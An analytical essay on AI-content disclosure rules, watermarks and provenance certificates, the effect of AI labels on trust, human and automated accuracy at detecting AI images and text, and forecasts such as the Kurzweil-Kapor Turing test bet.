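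The case for a duty to disclose is sound, and it doesn't depend on people being unable to tell AI output from human output. The average reader does a little better than chance, and some readers do far better. But most people aren't looking for AI when they scroll through a feed or open an email, while the provider knows the source of its output for certain and can easily record it. That would still be a good reason to require disclosure if training made the public much better at spotting AI.

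The case for requiring AI companies by law to mark their output is that a company that does so alone risks losing users to competitors that don't. A rule for everyone removes much of that risk. OpenAI dropped its plan for a text watermark in 2024, and Search Engine Journal reports that almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less if it added one.

Authorities can enforce the main duty in the EU and California, which is to mark AI output, even if people can't tell AI content from human content. A regulator can ask a company's system for a picture and check whether the file contains a mark. The regulator already knows that an AI made the picture. If a mark survives, it also makes it easy to catch a publisher who removes or omits the visible label.

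Enforcement is difficult when the content has no mark, because the regulator then needs a detector or an ordinary investigation. The code treats detectors that work without marks as optional and says they weren't mature enough to meet the law's requirements when the drafters finished in June 2026. That assessment is fair for images and video that have circulated online, on which many detectors have done badly. It seems too pessimistic for long English texts, on which the best detectors almost never flag human writing. Even for these texts, a flag is a better reason to begin an inquiry than to impose a fine, because "AI-generated" may mean anything from a machine's draft to a human draft polished by a machine.

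### What a missing mark means

Many generators don't mark their output. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch off a watermark that the software adds during generation, and some developers outside the EU will never add one. In early December 2026, Anthropic's list showed text watermarks on its current Claude models, but six older ones may not reliably apply them if a user changes certain settings. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* calls Claude's marking narrower than news coverage suggested.

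A missing mark is weaker evidence that an item is human-made when a smaller share of AI items carry marks. Suppose that 40 of 100 images are AI-made. If 80% of the AI images still carry a readable mark, the 68 unmarked images include eight AI ones, or 12%. If only 30% do, the 88 unmarked images include 28 AI ones, or 32%. In the second case, finding no mark lowers the chance that an image is AI-made only from 40% to 32%.

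Even the higher figure would be unreliable in a particular dispute, because people who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark, or remove the mark afterwards. The images that matter most are therefore the least likely to carry one. Marks will be better at identifying the output of people who have nothing to hide or haven't thought about it, who may still include a large share of students and careless publishers.

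The presence of a watermark also needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the concern that press officers who have Claude clean up, translate or format their own press releases could stamp them with an AI signature. The risk is small for light corrections, which leave nearly all of the person's words in place, but it is real for translations, because Claude chooses every word. The Commission's guidelines exempt AI translations from the marking duty, but Anthropic marks them anyway, so the English translation of a speech that a politician wrote in Finnish could carry an AI mark.

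The same ambiguity could help someone discredit a real document by having a chatbot translate it and then pointing to the watermark. The code calls on companies to consider attacks in which someone copies a mark onto other content, but here the mark would not be forged. It would correctly show that a chatbot produced the translation, and the mistake would be to conclude that the original document was fake.

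### How labels affect trust

Labels can change how people judge content in ways that lawmakers don't want. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that an AI had produced the whole article without human help.

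The code's drafters say that disclosure should tell people that a text came from AI, not whether it is trustworthy, but readers evidently don't separate the two. A newspaper that labels an accurate AI-assisted report may lose some readers' trust, while a false story written by hand needs no label. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that engagement drops significantly when people know that media is AI-generated. This gives publishers a reason to avoid labels, and the exception for text that an editor has reviewed lets them do so lawfully.

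Labeling a message as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI expert had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. Most of those given a label believed it, but the arguments changed views by about the same amount in every group. Readers can judge an argument on its merits but have to take a headline's source on trust, which might explain why labels mattered in the headline experiment and not in this one.

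Labelling some content can also change how people see the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that attaching warnings to some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate, which they called the implied truth effect. Viewers who get used to AI labels may likewise take an unlabelled deepfake for a real recording. That would be especially harmful because the most deceptive content is the least likely to be labelled.

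### Certifying genuine material

The alternative is to mark what is real. A camera can sign each photograph at capture, and a viewer can later check that the image came from that camera and that nobody has altered it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued at the end of 2025 that identifying real media would be more practical than identifying fakes. Several camera makers already sell models that sign photographs, and Google's Pixel 10 phones attach a C2PA record to every picture. California will require makers of cameras and phones sold from 2028 to offer the option of attaching such a record.

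Signing authentic work, unlike marking AI output, doesn't need the cooperation of AI companies. It relies on people who want to be believed, who therefore have good reason to keep the record intact. A signed photograph also doesn't become less credible when generators improve.

However, certification can fail at the moment of capture. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could be made to sign an image as a genuine photograph even though it had not captured that image. Someone can also use a certified camera to photograph a fake image on a high-quality print or screen, and the camera will give the photograph a valid signature.

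For years, most genuine material will have no provenance certificate, because people keep old phones and platforms strip records. A missing certificate is therefore no better evidence of AI than a missing watermark is of human authorship. If viewers came to expect certificates, they would distrust witnesses with cheap phones, and people who need anonymity might worry about what a record reveals.

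Certification is weakest for writing, because no device can certify where the words came from, as a camera can for a photograph. Software can record someone typing an essay, with every pause and correction, but the typist may be copying it from a chatbot on another screen.

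## Accuracy over time and forecasts of when detection fails

Marks and certificates will matter most if people and detectors can no longer recognise unmarked AI output. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data insight from Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identified AI images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. This decline doesn't establish that detection is about to fail, because it covers only people looking at images, and even for them 54% may not be as close to chance as it looks.

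### When 54% is close to chance

Das's wording suggests that 54% is a hit rate, the share of AI images correctly called "AI". Someone who can't tell AI images from photographs calls both "AI" equally often, so the chance level for a hit rate is the false-positive rate. If 54% were instead the share of all answers that were right, on an even mix of real and AI images, it would indeed be close to guessing.

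| If people call this share of real photographs AI | a 54% hit rate means a d′ of | and an accuracy on an even mix of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.38 | 72% |
| 26% | 0.74 | 64% |
| 32% | 0.57 | 61% |
| 51% | 0.08 | 52% |
| 54% | 0 | 50% |

The meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues implies that people wrongly suspect about a third of real items, so a rate of about 32% is plausible. If so, people still have modest skill with the newest images.

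Small studies that report both rates show that the hit rate alone can be misleading. In *Distinguishing Human From Machine* (Razak, 2026), 33 high school art students judged six human and six AI artworks. They recognised 50% of the AI works, which Razak equates with random guessing. But their overall accuracy was 59.8%, so they must have been right about nearly 70% of the human works, which gives a d′ of about 0.5.

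Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports a September 2025 market-research survey in which 301 US adults judged six photographs and six images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They correctly identified 52% of the AI images and 49% of the photographs. Their hit rate was slightly higher than the students', but their d′ was only 0.03, which means they were guessing. Even so, 42% of them felt confident or extremely confident that they could tell the difference.

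In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 participants sorted photographs and Midjourney images with an overall accuracy of 54%, taking 7.3 seconds per image on average. An unbiased judge with that accuracy has a d′ of 0.20, about a third of what Das's 54% would imply with a 32% false-positive rate. The researchers deliberately chose difficult images, so the result is weak evidence about the average Midjourney picture.

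### Whether people are getting worse

The fall from 71% to 54% is enough to calculate the change in d′, even without the false-positive rate, if the same people judged the old and new AI images mixed with the same photographs. The false-positive rate is then the same for both sets and cancels out, so d′ fell by z(0.71) − z(0.54), or 0.45. That is a large drop for untrained people, whose d′ is often below 1.

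The decline doesn't hold for every kind of image. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reports that participants in the Microsoft quiz were right about 45% of the images from generative adversarial networks, an older technology, compared with 63% of AI images overall. Guo and colleagues likewise found faces from a 2020 generator harder to recognise as AI-generated than faces from 2024 and 2025. The Microsoft researchers think the training data shapes the look of an image more than the type of model does. A generator's release date is therefore a poor guide to how hard its output is to spot, although Das's figures suggest that general-purpose image generators have become harder to spot.

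Comparing separate studies is even riskier. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes* reports that more than 50,000 people in an experiment by Kamali and colleagues were right about 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs. These rates give a d′ of 1.35, compared with 0.03 in the Conjointly survey. The two studies used different generators, pictures and participants. Kamali and colleagues also found that people did better when they looked for longer and when the picture was complicated. Individual participants recognised between 32% and 100% of the AI images.

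The judges also change over time. Yildirim reports that the number of deepfakes online grew by roughly 900% a year from 2023 to 2025. If people respond by suspecting more images, their hit rate will rise without any gain in skill. Training can also improve their skill. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, half an hour of training raised 32 analysts' accuracy by nine percentage points, from 72%. Most of the gain came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points, so the analysts had not simply learned to answer "AI" more often.

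### Falling human scores and rising detector scores

People's accuracy on new images seems to have fallen, while language models have become much better at judging whether AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found this improvement by giving the same documents to models from 2024 to 2026. Images and text are different media, but people and AI detectors also differ in accuracy on the same pictures. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, reports that people were 62% accurate in the Microsoft quiz. A detector that Microsoft was developing recognised at least 95% of the AI images from the same collection, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft study suggests folks can't tell the difference*.

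Both trends can hold because an image contains more than one clue. Suppose a generator draws hands badly and also leaves a faint regular pattern in the pixels. People notice only the hands, while a detector uses both. Once the developer fixes the hands, people drop to chance and the detector loses a little accuracy, or none if it mostly relied on the pattern. If the detector's makers improve how it reads the pattern, its accuracy rises while people's falls.

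If people are right 62% of the time, the total variation distance between AI images and photographs is at least 0.24. If Microsoft's detector was as accurate on photographs as on AI images, its results imply a distance of at least 0.90 for the same material.

### What "infeasible" has to specify

A forecast that detection will become infeasible can't be checked unless it specifies who is detecting what. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a 2025 working paper by Jabarian and Imas, offers a useful starting point called a policy cap. The detector's user sets a tolerable rate of false accusations, then compares detectors by how much AI text they catch within that limit. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only one of four detectors that still detected AI text accurately.

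One workable definition calls detection infeasible when the best available judge of a given kind can't catch half of the AI items while wrongly flagging at most 0.5% of the human ones. The judge needs a d′ of at least 2.58 to do that. The 50% and 0.5% thresholds are choices, and a newspaper that uses detection only to decide whether to make a phone call could accept many more false alarms.

The definition also has to fix the length of each item, the number of items from the same source, and whether the generator's maker or user helps or resists. On single items, the cases come out very differently:

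| Judge and material | Share of AI items caught | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained adults with a d′ of 0.57, one recent image | About 2% | No |
| Pangram 4.1, one fully AI-written text of several hundred words | 97% | Yes |
| Leading detectors, prose from a model trained on one author's books | 3% | No |
| Key holder, 200 watermarked words, 65% of them favoured | About 95% | Yes |
| Key holder, 40 watermarked words, 65% of them favoured | About 25% | No |

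Untrained adults would have failed this test from the start. They caught 71% of early Midjourney images with a 32% false-positive rate, which gives a d′ of 1.02. If they had been cautious enough to meet the 0.5% false-positive cap, they would have caught about 6% of those images. The fall to 54% matters to someone scrolling through a feed, but schools and courts could not have relied on these judgments even before it.

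A weak judge can become accurate when given more items. If one short post gives a d′ of 0.3, about 74 independent posts from the same account would raise it to 2.58, though posts by one author are never fully independent. Some detectors depend less on length than theory suggests. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's accuracy largely held up on passages under 50 words, where the other detectors became erratic. It also held up against a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection.

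A forecaster also needs enough human samples to know whether a detector stays under the false-positive cap. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.5% requires about 600 human items with no errors. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram on far more than that, but many detector studies use only a few hundred.

### Why the human trend gives no date for detectors

Early Midjourney models date from 2022, so the hit rate fell by 17 points in about three years between Das's two figures, or nearly six points a year. If the decline continued in a straight line from 54% in 2025, the hit rate would reach 50% in about eight months, and detection would already have failed.

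People lose all ability to tell AI images from photographs when their hit rate falls to the rate at which they call photographs AI, rather than to 50%. If they call 32% of photographs AI, the same line reaches that point in almost four years. If the line continued, people would recognise no AI images at all by about 2035, which would require them to be very good at spotting AI images and then to answer wrongly. Two data points aren't enough to show where the decline would level off.

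Even if we knew when people will stop being able to tell AI output from human output, we would not know when detectors will, because people's accuracy can fall while the difference between the two sources stays the same. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower on GPT-5's answers than on GPT-4's, while a simple formula refitted to the new answers lost six points. At those rates, people looking for the human's answer would reach chance within one more generation of models, and the formula would in about seven generations. The second number is not a forecast, but it shows how far apart the two dates can be on the same material.

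### Forecasts that have already come due

Turing's forecast for the year 2000, unlike most later ones, specified a date, a time limit and a success rate. Language models, including GPT-4, have since met its 70% condition, roughly 25 years later than he predicted. He also underestimated the storage needed. Llama 3.1 405B, which passed Jones and Bergen's test with a persona prompt, has 405 billion parameters, and storing them at eight bits each takes more than 3,000 times the capacity he expected.

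Later forecasters were also too optimistic. History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that computers would be able to pass the Turing test around 2020, and by 2005 had moved the date to 2029. In 2008, the researcher Shane Mueller predicted that a machine could complete a modified test, a "Cognitive Decathlon", within five years. That deadline passed about a decade before GPT-4 was released.

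The 2023 forecasts about detecting AI text had no dates. Three years and several generations of models later, the best detectors are more accurate than they were when Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection must eventually fail. That counts against their argument as a forecast for the next few years, but doesn't refute the argument itself, which assumes that models converge on human writing. OpenAI's 2023 statement that nobody can reliably detect all AI text is still true because of the word "all".

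### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The most carefully specified forecast is a $20,000 bet. In 2002, Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three, one representing each man and one neutral, picks three judges and three human contestants who are strangers to them. Each judge interviews the three people and the computer by text message for two hours each, without knowing which is which. All four may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

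- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- When the judges rank the four contestants from least to most human, its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people.

The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence isn't enhanced by machines, including external computers. Since the judges must be human in this sense, they apparently can't use a detector. Kurzweil could therefore win with a system that a detector would have recognised as AI at once.

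Chance plays a large part in such a small test. If the computer were indistinguishable from people, each judge would rank the four at random and call the lowest-ranked one the machine. The computer's median rank would then be in the upper half (3 or 4) half the time, and it would always pass in those cases. It would occasionally pass with a median of 2 as well, for a 56% chance of passing a single trial.

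A session consists of at least three trials, but the published rules don't say how many the computer has to pass. An indistinguishable computer would pass at least one of three trials 92% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and all three 18% of the time. The number of passes the committee requires could affect the result as much as the quality of the AI.

Two hours of questioning might also expose much that five minutes doesn't. Judges had a d′ of 0.34 for GPT-4 after five minutes. If evidence kept accumulating at the same rate, their d′ would be about 1.7 after two hours. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games gained little from the extra time, but they were untrained volunteers, and the committee can choose experts.

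*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot Eugene Goostman lacking after others announced that it had passed, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims. The final session is due in 2029, though either man could concede before then.

### What forecasters expect

Users of Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, have also forecast the bet's outcome. By October 2025, 525 people had answered Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and their combined forecast was an 85% chance. On a similar question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), 175 people gave a median date of 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That median implies only somewhat more than a 50% chance before 2030. The forecast may be lower because the second test is harder than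 Kurzweil's, or because the smaller group is more sceptical.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were less confident about the bet. A market called *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. It pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won. In November 2025, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two more markets on the same event, at 52% and 55%.

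Another Manifold market, *AGI When?*, forecasts the year in which an AI able to pass a high-quality adversarial test will exist. The expected year was 2032 in December 2025 and 2046 by May 2026, although AI models had improved a great deal in between. Traders' comments suggest a reason. Some doubted that anyone would build an AI able to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, and one recalled a suggestion that Kapor might win because the AI would be too obviously clever to pass for a person.

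These doubts are more about whether anyone will prepare a suitable system and run the test than about what AI can do. Jones and Bergen's results weaken the first doubt, since a prompt was enough to make models pose as people for 15 minutes without special training. Still, a low price on such a market may mean only that traders expect no one to organise the test, so it shouldn't reassure anyone who worries about fraud.

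### What would move a forecast

Forecasts of when people will fail to detect AI images would benefit most from a yearly survey in which a new sample of people judges the same old AI images, a set of new ones, and the same photographs. Results on the old images would show whether the public was getting better or worse at detection, and results on the new ones would show whether the generators were getting better or worse at fooling people. If, for several years in a row, people labeled new AI images as AI no more often than they labeled photographs as AI, we could say that untrained people had reached chance. If half an hour of training still restored a clear lead over guessing, the images would still contain cues that people could see but had not learned to use.

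A detector's accuracy on long texts can stay near 100% while the difference between AI and human writing shrinks. The number of words it needs to catch half of the AI texts within the 0.5% cap would show the change sooner. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a d′ of 5.6 on 751 words in the test by Desai and colleagues, should need about 160 words if every word adds equal and independent evidence. If that number doubled, the evidence per word would have fallen by 29%. If it doubled every year, the detector would catch only half of 640-word AI essays after two years. Nobody has published such a series for successive models, and real detectors may not follow this simple formula, so testers would have to measure the number of words directly.

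Testers should measure a detector's accuracy twice for each new generator, first on the day of release and again after the detector's developers have retrained it on the generator's output. If accuracy is poor at first but recovers fully, the detector was out of date. If retraining recovers less with each generation, human and AI text are probably becoming more alike, and the forecast of Sadasivan and colleagues would start to look right. Detection would also fail sooner if a large developer trained its models to write like particular people.

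The odds on the bet should change when the Long Now Foundation appoints the committee and publishes how many trials a computer must pass. A rehearsal would be even more informative if it used two-hour interviews and judges who had practised on AI opponents and learned after each game whether they were right.
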